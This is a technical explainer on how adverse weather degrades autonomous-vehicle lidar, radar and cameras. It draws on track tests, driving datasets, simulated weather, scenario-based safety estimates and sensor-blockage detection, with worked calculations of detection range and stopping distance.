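In fog with a visibility (meteorological optical range) of 60 metres, a lidar may fail to detect a dark object at much shorter distances, while a radar may detect a car far beyond 60 metres. A regulator that tests vehicles in such fog therefore cannot assume that every sensor works up to 60 metres.

Weather can weaken a sensor's signal in the air or leave water, ice or dirt on the sensor itself. These deposits can stay on the sensor after the vehicle has driven out of the bad weather.

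### Lidar in fog

Fog droplets scatter light and absorb a little of it. Their radii range from 0.01 to 15 micrometres, according to *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025). Many are therefore larger than the wavelength of a typical lidar, about 0.9 micrometres, and scatter its light strongly.

*FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset with three grades of fog, applies the standard attenuation law. If α is the attenuation coefficient, a pulse that travels to an object at distance *R* and back keeps a fraction e^(−2α*R*) of its strength. The reflected light also spreads out on the way back, which weakens the echo by the square of the distance. For an object that reflects a fraction *ρ* of the light, the strength of the echo is proportional to

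*ρ* · e^(−2α*R*) / *R*²

Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, tested a lidar that can detect a surface reflecting 10% of the light at 220 metres. Suppose that this is its range in clear air, and that fog weakens its infrared pulses as much as visible light. At a visibility of 60 metres, α is about 3/60, or 0.05 per metre. The lidar loses the surface when its echo is as weak as one from 220 metres in clear air:

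e^(−0.1*R*) / *R*² = 1 / 220²

Taking square roots and rearranging gives *R* · e^(0.05*R*) = 220, so *R* is about 36 metres. On a wet road, the taxi could stop within that distance from a speed of about 15 m/s (54 km/h).

The same calculation gives the ranges below. The visibilities of 165, 100 and 50 metres are *FogDrive*'s light, moderate and dense fog.

| Visibility | Surface reflecting 10% | Same surface, twice the laser power | Surface reflecting 80% |
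| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear air | 220 m | 311 m | 622 m |
| 165 m | 66 m | 77 m | 100 m |
| 100 m | 50 m | 57 m | 72 m |
| 60 m | 36 m | 41 m | 50 m |
| 50 m | 32 m | 36 m | 44 m |

The lidar's range for the darker surface is 40% of the visibility in light fog but 64% in dense fog, so a developer can't apply a ratio measured in one density of fog to another.

Doubling the laser's power adds 91 metres to its range in clear air but only 5 metres at a visibility of 60 metres, so a stronger laser helps little in fog. Changing the wavelength from 0.905 to 1.55 micrometres may not help much either, because droplets much larger than both wavelengths should scatter them about equally. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a literature review, reports that lidars at 1.55 micrometres are less sensitive to fog than those at 0.905, which may be true of some fogs.

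These ranges are probably too long, because fog also reflects light back to the lidar. A typical lidar detects peaks in the light returning along each ray, reports the two or three strongest, and discards the rest. If fog near the sensor produces stronger peaks than the car behind it, the lidar discards the car's echo.

In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a car's echo was among the three strongest peaks that a lidar received through fog. They parked one to three cars 10 to 20 metres from the lidar in an outdoor car park and used a fog machine to put patches of fog in between. In the hardest grade, where the cars' echoes had less than 40% of their clear-air strength, this happened on only 34.9% of the rays aimed at the cars.

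In uniform fog, the signal from a car 15 metres away would weaken by that much at a visibility of about 98 metres. The attenuation law alone would predict that a car this close is easy to detect. The comparison is rough because the fog was patchy. Ikeda and colleagues also graded the fog by lost signal instead of measuring visibility, so a developer cannot turn their result directly into a weather limit.

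At 15 metres, the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high would intercept nearly 8,000 of this lidar's closely spaced rays, so the lidar could still outline the car after losing two-thirds of them. At 60 metres, the car would intercept only a sixteenth as many. Ikeda and colleagues propose recording all the returning light so that software can search for the weak echoes that a normal lidar discards.

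Lee's *Reading the Fog* (2026) estimates a lidar's maximum detection range in much thicker natural fog at 17 to 19 metres, calculated from the fog's own echoes in two recordings from real vehicles. The attenuation Lee found corresponds to a visibility of about 14 metres. With a range of 17 metres, the taxi could not safely exceed about 10 m/s on a wet road.

### False echoes from rain, spray and snow

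A single larger drop or snowflake can return an echo strong enough for the lidar to report as a point. According to the fibre-laser work, heavier rain or snow adds more of these points, and software has to remove them or the vehicle may react to an obstacle that isn't there. Neumeister and Pape cite earlier reports of lidar systems mistaking snowflakes, and even a water-filled pothole, for obstacles.

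Filtering out snow can also remove real objects. A filter that deletes every cluster of fewer than five points would remove most snowflakes, but also a distant pedestrian in dark clothing who returns only four. The developer has to trade off braking for snow against missing people, and the best setting for light snow may be a bad one for a blizzard.

The number of points is also a poor measure of how well a lidar is working. Smith and colleagues aimed a lidar at highly reflective panels less than 50 metres away. In heavy rain and in fog, the echoes became weaker but the number of points on a panel went up, probably because the wet surface scattered more light. A monitor that relied on the number of points could have indicated that the lidar was performing better.

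### Contrast, glare and a wet window

A camera needs contrast between an object and its background. In fog, the contrast fades roughly as e^(−α*x*) over a distance *x*, and scattered daylight adds a grey haze. At half the visibility distance, an object keeps about 22% of its contrast. Light travels only one way, from the object to the camera, which gives a camera some advantage over a lidar by day, but at night the camera depends on headlights or street lamps.

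Smith and colleagues photographed a high-contrast edge and measured how much of its fine detail reached the image. In the first rain event they studied, which peaked at 112 mm/h, detail improved as visibility rose to about 1,000 metres, then levelled off. In the second, with rain below 7 mm/h, the images remained stable for half an hour. Droplets then formed on the window of the camera's housing, and the images were at times worse than in the heavier rain.

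An ODD limit of 10 mm/h would have allowed driving during the second event but not during the worst part of the first. It would still have allowed driving when this camera produced some of its worst images.

Low sun can saturate part of a camera image and hide whatever is in that part. Neumeister and Pape tested this by driving five cars with driver-assistance systems round a curve towards a sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon. Two of the cars lost the lane markings, but both had also lost them on the same curve without glare, so these failures are weak evidence about the effect of the sun. Another car kept its lane in all three runs. The last two drove much as they had without glare, although one issued a takeover request in two of its seven runs. The summary of the winter round of tests reports takeover requests in about half of the runs, but the detailed results list them in two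 of fourteen.

Snow can also create misleading contrast. In one test, the driver steered towards the edge of the lane and let go of the wheel. When snow completely covered the markings, one car displayed lane lines in four of seven runs but left its lane in all seven. The testers thought the edge of the snow stood out more sharply than paint on bare asphalt, so the car may have detected a line in the wrong place.

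### Radar in fog and heavy rain

Automotive radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet. The droplets therefore scatter very little of the signal, and the loss in fog depends mostly on how much liquid water the air contains. Raindrops are often a millimetre or more across, so they affect radar more than fog droplets do.

*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites research that found only negligible effects of rain and fog on radar. Smith and colleagues measured a much larger effect in extreme rain. They used a test site that the National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office built at Cardington in England. It had fixed targets up to 250 metres from the sensors and operated in natural weather from January 2022 to March 2024. During rain of more than 100 mm/h, with some hail, the radar return from a target 175 metres away fell by 20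 decibels, to a hundredth of its usual strength.

These findings are compatible because the signal loss can fairly be called "negligible" in ordinary rain but not in a cloudburst. In that day's rain, the return fell by about 0.157 decibels for each extra millimetre per hour. At that rate, the radar would lose about 30% of its signal at 10 mm/h, which is small for a sensor that must handle a huge range of signal strengths, and 84% at 50 mm/h.

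The effect of signal loss on a radar's range depends on whether the loss occurs in the air or on the radar's cover. The echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power of distance. If a radar can detect a car at 200 metres when dry, 20 decibels of loss from water on its cover divides that range by the fourth root of 100, reducing it to 63 metres. If rain in the air causes the same loss over 175 metres, the range falls only to about 102 metres, because there is less rain between the radar and a nearer car. A developer who knows the total loss but not where it occurs could be wrong about the range by nearly 40 metres.

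Smith and colleagues found signs of this surface loss in fog. Visibility stayed low through the night of 18 March 2022, but the radar signal kept falling towards morning. They attribute the decline to moisture building up on the sensor and targets. The signal from one of the three targets remained low even after the fog cleared.

In Neumeister and Pape's tests, modest amounts of slush on a heated radar disrupted adaptive cruise control, which uses the radar to keep a distance from the car ahead. In natural snowfall, one car's cruise control would not engage, and the car displayed "Reduced Radar Visibility".

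Radar also has low resolution. At Cardington, the radar recorded only one or a few points per target, while the lidar recorded about 1,160 points on a panel 37 metres away. In fog, radar may detect an object that other sensors can't, but it is much harder to tell from a few points whether the object is a pedestrian or a metal post.

### Five cars in artificial weather

For the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), Neumeister and Pape measured the behaviour of whole cars on a closed track in Ohio in March 2018 and January 2019. All five Level 2 cars had cameras, and four also had radar. In the first round, nozzles sprayed water over about 300 metres of road while three of the cars followed another vehicle at 32 or 48 km/h. The published results give no rainfall rate, so readers cannot compare the spray with an ODD limit.

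The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) summarizes tests in which three cars encountered spray while following another vehicle. Car A lost track of the vehicle ahead for up to two seconds and sped up slightly. Car C sped up by almost 8 km/h in one run before it detected the vehicle again. Car B braked hard on all six runs, at 3.2 to 4.1 m/s², as if the spray were a stationary object. Car B had fewer sensors than the other two and is presumably the vision-only car in the summary's headline.

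For the ice test, technicians chilled the cars overnight to −9 °C and sprayed water on the sensors until the ice was about 6 millimetres thick. This disabled the assistance on all three cars. The testers then scraped ice away and tried again in simulated stop-and-go traffic. The table shows how close each car came to the vehicle ahead.

| Car | Clear weather | Artificial rain | After partial ice removal |
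| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.9–5.5 m | 6.1–7.8 m | 1.9–3.8 m |
| B | 1.9–2.3 m | 0.3–1.8 m | Would not operate |
| C | 4.2–4.3 m | 5.6–6.3 m | 1.1–1.5 m |

Car A had a thin layer of ice on its radar and a clear camera, while Car C had some ice left in front of its camera and a clear radar. Both cars had kept further back in rain than in clear weather, but they came much closer with ice.

Thick ice was arguably safer than thin ice, because the cars would not operate with it. With a thin layer, the system could still sense enough to stay on but not enough to keep its usual distance. Car B avoided this risk by not operating with any ice, though this was inconvenient for its driver.

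In the second round, testers found a similar problem with salt brine, which often sprays up from winter roads. After they sprayed it on the sensors, car D's average closest distance at 32 km/h fell from 11.4 metres to 8.3, while car E's barely changed. A snow-gun test was less informative. At 48 km/h, car D came about 6 metres closer than in clear weather and car E stayed about 7 metres further back, but both differences appeared before the cars reached the snow, so something else had probably changed between the runs.

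### A lidar car and a camera car in winter

The FHWA's third phase, in 2020 and 2021, included a direct comparison on snow and ice between a Level 2 car with several cameras and a prototype Level 3 car with lidar (Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz, *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3*). The cars kept their lanes, changed lanes, crossed a junction and stopped for a soft dummy car. The test plan called for at least seven runs of each scenario.

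The lidar car did better overall. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Equip Automated Vehicles with Redundant Driving Automation System Components for Enhanced Safety* (2024) therefore advises developers to consider lidar over cameras for winter.

The comparison doesn't justify that advice, because the lidar car also had a detailed map of the track and more advanced automation. When snow covers the lane markings, a car that knows its own position can use a map to locate the lane. Boyapati and colleagues note that lidar has limited ability to detect pavement markings, so the map could have accounted for much of the advantage in lane keeping. To isolate the effect of lidar, testers would have to give the camera car the same map and comparable driving software.

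### Cameras alone or a mix of sensors

Tesla and Elon Musk have argued publicly for years that good enough software should be able to drive from camera images, because people drive using their eyes, and road signs and markings are designed for them. Cameras are also cheap, and Tesla argues that adding other sensors can make a car less safe. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to choose which sensor to rely on, and a wrong choice means either a collision or needless braking.

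Developers such as Waymo and Aurora combine cameras, lidar and radar, arguing that different sensors fail in different conditions. Lidar measures distance directly and emits its own light, while radar still works in fog too thick for lidar or cameras. The developers accept the work of reconciling the sensors' readings in order to have a backup when one sensor fails.

The measurements support Tesla on one point, that lidar is not an all-weather sensor. At a visibility of 60 metres, the example lidar cannot detect a dark surface beyond 36 metres. At that distance, an object still has about 17% of its contrast for a camera. These figures do not show whether camera software can recognise a pedestrian at that contrast, but adding a lidar would not let a car drive through thick fog as it would in clear air.

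Radar is a strong reason to combine different types of sensor, because fog itself barely affects its signal. It might detect a stopped lorry that neither the camera nor the lidar can. However, the radar's cover must stay clear, and the car still needs another sensor to tell a pedestrian from a post.

The comparison between cameras and human eyes is limited because a driver looks through a large windscreen cleared by wipers and can move their head to see past a drop. A camera without a wiper may lose much of its image to a few droplets, as one did in light rain at Cardington. The camera-only approach therefore depends heavily on keeping every lens clean.

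The track tests show that disagreement between sensors is a real engineering problem, but they do not show that using cameras alone solves it. Two cars with radar sometimes lost the vehicle ahead in the spray and accelerated, while the presumably vision-only car braked for an obstacle that did not exist. The cars were different models from 2016 and 2018 with different software, so the results cannot show which approach is safer today.

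In principle, a camera-only car could match a careful human in fog by slowing down as much as that person would. It would need to recognise how far its cameras can detect hazards, and it would have no independent sensor to correct a wrong estimate. On present evidence, a mix of sensors that includes radar seems safer in fog, though none of these studies compared otherwise identical cars with and without radar in a controlled test.

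### What chambers and tracks leave out

The intensity of artificial rain often differs from the intensity the operators set. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites calibrations of two European test facilities. At a setting of 50 mm/h, CARISSMA in Germany delivered about 31 mm/h and PAVIN in France about 39 mm/h. A developer who passed a test at CARISSMA and wrote 50 mm/h into the operational design domain (ODD) would have overstated the tested rainfall by about 60%.

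Rain intensity can also vary within a single test area. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in a space of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. With the equipment on one setting, the rain along two possible sensor lines of sight was equivalent to 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h. Moving the target a short distance could therefore change the result as much as a change in the weather.

Droplet size also affects the measurements. Xia and colleagues describe a chamber study in which a lidar recorded fewer points on its target as the rain grew heavier, but the number partly recovered at 120 mm/h. This heaviest setting used a different arrangement of nozzles, which changed the drops. Smith and colleagues report that a lidar in another chamber recorded the sprinkler showers as vertical pillars. Chamber walls can also reflect radar signals, and a chamber may be too short to test sensors at the distances that matter on a motorway.

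Testers usually study one condition at a time to isolate its effect. On a real road, a car may encounter rain, darkness, oncoming headlights and spray from a lorry all at once. Smith and colleagues give the example of fog under a sunny sky, where scattered sunlight can make a camera's view worse than either condition would alone. A short test on a clean car also will not reproduce the mud and slush that build up over hours of driving.

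Most tests use only a few targets, and these are often easy to detect. Radar engineers use metal reflectors that return a strong signal, and the lidar panels at Cardington were highly reflective. In the calculated example, an 80% reflective surface can be detected at 50 metres, while a 10% reflective surface in the same conditions can't be detected beyond 36 metres. A taxi that set its speed using the detection range for the more reflective surface would be driving too fast to stop for someone in a dark coat.

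Outdoor sites avoid artificial droplets, but natural weather is hard to measure. Even with five instruments measuring raindrops across the Cardington site, Smith and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in rainfall rate at up to about 20 mm/h in the heaviest rain. An operator relying on ordinary weather radar would know the rainfall less precisely. Smith and colleagues conclude that this uncertainty, together with water on the sensors, limits how well a weather reading can define safe operation, and that the vehicle must also monitor its own sensing as it drives.

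## Recorded datasets and simulated weather

Developers test whether a vehicle's software will recognise a pedestrian by running it on recordings of real driving in which annotators have marked the cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Measurements of echo strength or image contrast do not show whether the software will do so. Developers can run every new version of the software on the same recorded snowstorm. If they have no recording of the weather they need, they simulate it.

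### How perception is scored

Detection software draws a three-dimensional box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. The box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the one the annotator drew. The usual measure of overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. At a threshold of 0.5, a box of the right size around a 4.5-metre car can be up to 1.5 metres too far forward or back and still count as correct.

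Suppose a recording contains ten cars. If the software reports only the boxes with the highest confidence scores, it might report five, all correct. Its precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, is 100%, and its recall, the share of real cars it finds, is 50%. If it also reports boxes with lower scores, it might report twelve, of which eight are correct. Precision falls to 67% and recall rises to 80%. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, so it is high for software that finds most objects with few false alarms.

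Average precision counts every miss equally, wherever it happens. The invented figures below are for two detectors that each miss 20 of 100 pedestrians in fog.

| Distance | Pedestrians | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–20 m | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 20–40 m | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 40–60 m | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 60–80 m | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| 80–100 m | 20 | 10 | 4 |

Detectors A and B could have the same average precision if they raised the same number of false alarms. But a taxi travelling at 16 m/s on a wet road needs 40 metres to stop. Within that distance, detector A finds everyone and detector B misses one person in five.

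How long a miss lasts also matters. If a detector processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in a random 20% of them, the chance that it misses the pedestrian for a full second is about one in ten million. But if it misses them because their coat is dark, it may keep missing them until the vehicle is too close to stop.

Even the direction of an error can matter. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) distinguishes safe from unsafe errors. If the software places a stopped car two metres too close, the taxi stops early, but if it places the car two metres too far away, the taxi may hit it.

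In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors would matter to a driver. They ran three detection systems on two large datasets of recorded driving. For each missed object, they calculated the hardest braking needed to avoid it, and for each false alarm, the speed lost to needless braking. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

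The method probably still overcounts critical errors, because it ignores lanes. In one of the collections, roughly 90% of the missed cars that it classed as critical were outside the vehicle's path. In snow, however, the method could miss real dangers, because it classes a missed object as critical only if avoiding it takes braking of at least 4 m/s², and a car on snow may manage only 2 m/s².

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed scoring detections by how much they change the vehicle's planned path, and found that people agreed with this score more often than with existing ones. But *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that standard scores predicted collisions and driving quality in simulation better than a planning-based score did. That study used only one planner, so its result might not hold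 for others.

A strong correlation helps a developer choose between two detectors, but it does not show how many crashes a ten-point fall in average precision would cause, because that also depends on how much the vehicle slows down. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks its safety score directly against the collision rate in a simulation where the vehicle reacts to what it detects.

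### Recordings of bad weather

KITTI, an influential collection of driving data from 2012, contains only clear conditions. Researchers began to release datasets recorded in bad weather around 2020. Seeing Through Fog combines camera, lidar and radar data from winter drives through northern Europe with recordings from a fog chamber. The Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset covers snowy roads around Waterloo, Ontario.

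ACDC followed in 2021 with camera images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Each comes with an image of the same place in good conditions, so researchers can compare the two. For Boreas, a team in Toronto drove one route repeatedly over a year, which allows similar comparisons for lidar and radar.

K-Radar, from South Korea, added 4D radar, which measures an object's height as well as its distance, direction and speed. Its 58 sequences have become a common test for systems that combine sensors. However, its foggy and clear sequences come from separate drives.

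### Scores in fog, rain and snow

Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, trained one network that can use any combination of camera, lidar and radar. The table gives the network's percentage average precision for cars on K-Radar, with an overlap threshold of 0.3.

| Sensors | Normal weather | Fog | Rain | Heavy snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
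| Camera | 14.9 | No result | No result | No result |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 92.9 | 64.3 | 54.5 |
| Radar | 40.7 | 84.4 | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| Camera and lidar | 78.3 | 93.4 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.7 | 95.5 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| All three | 78.8 | 93.7 | 72.9 | 65.8 |

The score for lidar alone was about 19 points lower in heavy snow than in normal weather, and the score for all three sensors was 13 points lower. Adding radar to lidar raised the score by 5 points in normal weather and by 11 in heavy snow, which supports using radar as a backup.

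But the lidar also scored 20 points higher in fog than in normal weather, and fog cannot have helped it. The foggy drives probably had cars that were closer or easier to separate. The radar's score rose in heavy snow, which suggests that the snowy scenes were also easier. If so, heavy snow harms lidar more than the table shows.

Paek and Kong also tested the network with damaged sensors. Over all weather, it scored 79.3 with three working sensors, 77.6 with a damaged camera and 58.9 with a damaged lidar. The camera alone scored only 14.9 in normal weather, so the small drop when it was damaged does not show that cameras are unimportant. Paek and Kong trained the camera's part of the network only on normal and overcast scenes, and they acknowledge its weakness as a limitation.

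In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of unequal scenes by degrading the same recordings. They blurred patches of the camera images shaped like real dirt on a lens and deleted lidar points at random, without retraining the software.

| Sensors in use | Clean | Camera blurred | 90% of lidar points deleted |
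| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | 35.6 | 20.9 | Not applicable |
| Lidar | 64.7 | Not applicable | 34.1 |
| Camera and lidar | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

The lidar's score fell slowly at first and was still 56.9 after Kumar and colleagues deleted 60% of the points. In one scene with 90% deleted, the software missed an object and then detected it five samples later, when it was closer. The dataset has two samples a second, so the delay was 2.5 seconds, in which a taxi at 16 m/s would travel 40 metres.

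A blocked sensor can also make a system perform worse when the other sensors work well. Nine of K-Radar's 58 sequences have a camera view completely covered by snow, rain or fog. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) added the camera to two existing systems that used lidar and radar, and retrained them. On these nine sequences, one system's score fell from 59.0 to 55.6 and the other's from 38.8 to 25.4.

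This partly supports Tesla's argument that an extra sensor can make a car less safe. But Park and colleagues largely solved the problem by training the software to estimate which parts of each image were reliable and to give the rest less weight. The scores returned to 59.0 and 38.4, and the camera still helped when its view was clear.

### Three ways to simulate weather

The simplest method is to alter a recording made in good weather, as Kumar and colleagues did. The scene stays the same, so any change in the score comes from the alteration. But deleting lidar points at random imitates fog poorly, because it removes the same share of points from a car at 10 metres as from one at 50, whereas real fog weakens the distant car's echoes far more. It also adds none of the false echoes that fog and snow produce.

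A physical model uses the attenuation law to weaken each recorded lidar echo according to its distance, and deletes those that become too weak to detect. A more detailed model also adds echoes from the fog itself, which the lidar can record instead of the echo from a car. To do this accurately, the developer needs to know the droplet sizes, how well each surface reflects, and which echo the lidar records when it receives several.

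Developers can also simulate the whole scene. *RealDriveSim* (2025) is a synthetic dataset of 133,780 frames in which the software places the traffic, renders the sensor data and labels every object. The labels are exact even in thick fog, where a human annotator might miss someone. Only 346 of its 6,689 sequences, about 5%, have adverse conditions, even though bad weather takes little more work to simulate than clear weather.

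Generative models learn from examples what bad weather looks like and alter images of clear scenes to match. *RealWeather* (2026) describes a model that adds raindrops on the windscreen, splashes, reflections on wet roads and settled snow, which simpler methods often handle badly. The model scored highest for realism and visual quality among the methods compared. However, a realistic image can still contain errors that affect a detector. If the model makes a distant pedestrian slightly too sharp, for example, a viewer may not notice, but the test becomes too easy.

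*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) combined a simulator with two kinds of generative model to turn images of clear conditions into images of adverse ones. It then used ACDC's clear images and its own artificial ones to train software that labels the parts of a scene. On ACDC's real images of bad weather, the regions the software labelled overlapped with the correct ones by 78.6% on average, which rivalled the best existing methods. This is good evidence that artificial weather is useful for training, but a safety test also requires the software to fail about as often in artificial weather as it would in real weather.

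### Checking simulated weather against real weather

Xia and colleagues distinguish two ways to check a simulation. A direct check compares the simulated conditions with measurements of real ones. For their artificial rain, they compared the sizes and speeds of the drops with about 10,000 samples of real rainfall. An indirect check compares the effects of those conditions, so they also compared a lidar's response to a target in the artificial rain with its response in 728 samples from real rain.

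Both checks are necessary. A simulator might model raindrops perfectly but leave out the water on the lidar's window. Another might give the right average score because two errors cancel out, such as echoes that are too weak and a road surface that is too easy to filter. That simulator could be badly wrong on a different road.

In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared real and simulated weather for several sensors. They recorded about 700 km of driving around Beijing in the winter of 2023–24, in normal weather, fog, and light and moderate snow. They trained detectors on the normal-weather recordings, then tested them on the real bad-weather recordings and on normal-weather recordings with simulated weather added. The table gives the average precision for cars with one of the simulation methods and one of the two radars.

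| Sensor | Light snow: real / simulated | Moderate snow: real / simulated | Fog: real / simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | 25.2 / 21.8 | 9.1 / 15.4 | 7.9 / 29.9 |
| Lidar | 54.1 / 25.6 | 58.2 / 22.7 | 37.6 / 24.4 |
| Radar | 32.6 / 29.4 | 44.1 / 28.4 | 9.0 / 28.6 |

The camera scored much higher in simulated fog than in real fog, while the lidar scored lower. A developer who relied on the simulation would have concluded that the camera was the better sensor in fog, although the lidar scored nearly five times as high as the camera in real fog. For the camera and the radar, scores in simulated light snow were closer to those in real light snow. Wang and colleagues count a simulation as good if its score is within 30% of the real one, which is a generous margin for setting a weather limit. Another method gave the lidar the same score in light and moderate snow, so a developer could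 not use it to set a snow limit.

Some of these differences come from the roads and traffic, because Wang and colleagues used different scenes for simulated and real weather. Fog barely weakens radar, yet the radar scored 9.0 in real fog and 32.6 in light snow, while the scores on K-Radar were 84.4 in fog and 66.1 in light snow. The choice of scenes probably explains more of these radar results than the weather does. A fairer test would add simulated fog to a clear recording of one road and compare the result with a recording of real fog on the same road.

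The labels may also introduce errors, because the annotators worked from the lidar data. If fog hid a pedestrian from the lidar, the annotators may not have marked that person. Software that missed the pedestrian would then lose no points, while radar software that detected them would be marked down for a false alarm. The lidar's score in real fog may therefore be too high.

### Scenario testing, step by step

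Dangerous events are rare, so recorded datasets contain few of them. In scenario-based testing, developers choose an event and simulate many versions of it. For example, to estimate how often an automated taxi would hit a pedestrian who crosses in front of it, a developer could vary the rain rate, the pedestrian's speed and the light. Splitting each of these three parameters into two ranges gives eight groups of simulations.

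For each group, the developer draws 1,000 random combinations, such as rain of 23 mm/h and a pedestrian running at 2.8 m/s at night, and runs each in the simulator. The developer then finds out how often each group occurs in real traffic. In this invented example, heavy rain falls during 1% of crossings, 20% of crossings happen at night and 10% of pedestrians run. If these three conditions are independent, multiplying their frequencies gives each group's share of crossings.

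| Light | Rain | Pedestrian | Collisions in 1,000 runs | Share of crossings | Collisions per million crossings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | None or light | Walking | 0 | 71.28% | 0 |
| Day | None or light | Running | 1 | 7.92% | 79 |
| Night | None or light | Walking | 1 | 17.82% | 178 |
| Night | None or light | Running | 5 | 1.98% | 99 |
| Day | Heavy | Walking | 5 | 0.72% | 36 |
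| Day | Heavy | Running | 40 | 0.08% | 32 |
| Night | Heavy | Walking | 60 | 0.18% | 108 |
| Night | Heavy | Running | 400 | 0.02% | 80 |

The taxi crashed in 512 of the 8,000 runs, or 6.4%, but this is a poor estimate of the collision rate in real driving because each group had the same number of runs. Weighting the groups by how often they occur gives 612 collisions per million crossings, or about 0.06%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes the last step, multiplying this rate by how many times the scenario occurs per hour of driving. If someone crosses in front of the taxi like this once every 100 hours, the taxi would have one such collision about every 163,000 hours.

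The frequencies can easily be wrong. People run to get out of the rain, so the three parameters are not independent. If half of pedestrians run in heavy rain, the total rises to 996 per million, even with the same taxi and simulator. The developer therefore has to measure how people behave in each kind of weather, because traffic data from dry days would not show the difference.

The sensor model matters just as much. Suppose the simulated lidar detects pedestrians from too far away in heavy rain, and the true collision rates in heavy rain are twice the simulated ones. With the corrected share of runners, the total becomes 1,636 per million, or one collision every 61,000 hours. Two assumptions that looked reasonable have made the taxi appear almost three times as safe as it is. The comparison between real and simulated fog suggests that a sensor model could plausibly have errors this large.

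Chance also makes the results uncertain. The taxi had no collisions in 1,000 simulated daytime runs in dry weather or light rain with someone walking, but a true rate of 3 in 1,000 would produce that result about 5% of the time. Because this group makes up 71% of crossings, that rate would add more than 2,000 collisions per million crossings, more than all the other groups combined. The developer should therefore run many more simulations of ordinary conditions, in addition to the dramatic ones.

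Whether scenario testing finds failures faster than ordinary driving depends on which scenarios the failures occur in. Of the 8,000 runs, 1,000 had someone running at night in heavy rain, but fewer than two would have if the runs had followed the frequencies on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) shows that dividing tests equally between scenarios works better than following those frequencies when failures are concentrated in a rare scenario. If they are concentrated in a common one, equal division wastes most of the tests on scenarios that the vehicle handles well.

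Subset simulation can estimate the rate of rare failures with fewer runs. The developer might first find that the taxi comes within 5 metres of the pedestrian in 10% of runs. Starting from those runs, the software generates similar ones and finds that 10% of them come within 1 metre. It then generates runs similar to those and finds that 10% end in a collision. The estimated overall collision rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

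Engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already use similar techniques but have serious difficulty with scenarios that have many parameters. The developer has to leave some parameters out, and if water on the lidar's window is one of them, the simulations will never reveal the collisions it causes.

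## How a vehicle detects lost sensing and responds

Suppose a taxi travelling at 25 m/s on a wet road enters a fog bank that cuts its detection range to 40 metres, for which the highest safe speed is 16 m/s. If the taxi needs 2 seconds to recognise the fog, it covers 50 metres before it begins to respond. Its brakes then take half a second to act and slow it at 4 m/s².

| Stage | Time | Distance |
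| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising the fog | 2.0 s | 50 m |
| Waiting for the brakes to act | 0.5 s | 12.5 m |
| Slowing from 25 to 16 m/s | 2.25 s | 46 m |
| Total | 4.75 s | about 109 m |

For nearly five seconds, the taxi is driving too fast for its detection range. If a stopped car comes into range during the first two seconds, the taxi will hit it at about 20 m/s (72 km/h), even if it brakes as soon as it detects the car. Recognising the fog a second sooner would save 25 metres, while braking at 5 m/s² instead of 4 would save only 9. But software that reacts faster tends to raise more false alarms.

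### Finding and removing dirt

Blockage detection checks for dirt, water or ice on the sensor itself. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) trained networks to sort every pixel of a camera image into one of four classes, from clear to opaque. For example, a thin film of dust counts as transparent and mud as opaque. The best network in their main comparison labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly, while an older method that classified small tiles of the image scored 87.4%. The two scores are only roughly comparable because the older method's developers tested it on a much larger set of images, most of which are not public.

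The 94.0% figure does not give the false alarm rate. About 39% of the pixels in the public images are clear. If the test images had the same mix, a 6% error rate could mean that the network marked anywhere from none to about 15% of the clear pixels as dirty. The errors also include mistaking one grade of dirt for another, which matters less.

Beránek and colleagues also found flawed or inconsistent labels on about 2,600 images. The published training and test sets contained near-identical frames of the same scenes, so a network could score well by memorising those scenes. They divided the images again to prevent this, but scores on the original sets may be too high.

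The position of the dirt can matter more than the amount. A pedestrian 40 metres away fills about 0.03% of the image from a camera that covers 100 by 60 degrees. A dirt detector could label 99% of pixels correctly and still miss the droplet that hides this person. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds artificial dirt to recorded images at three levels of severity, so developers can test how much dirt triggers the detector.

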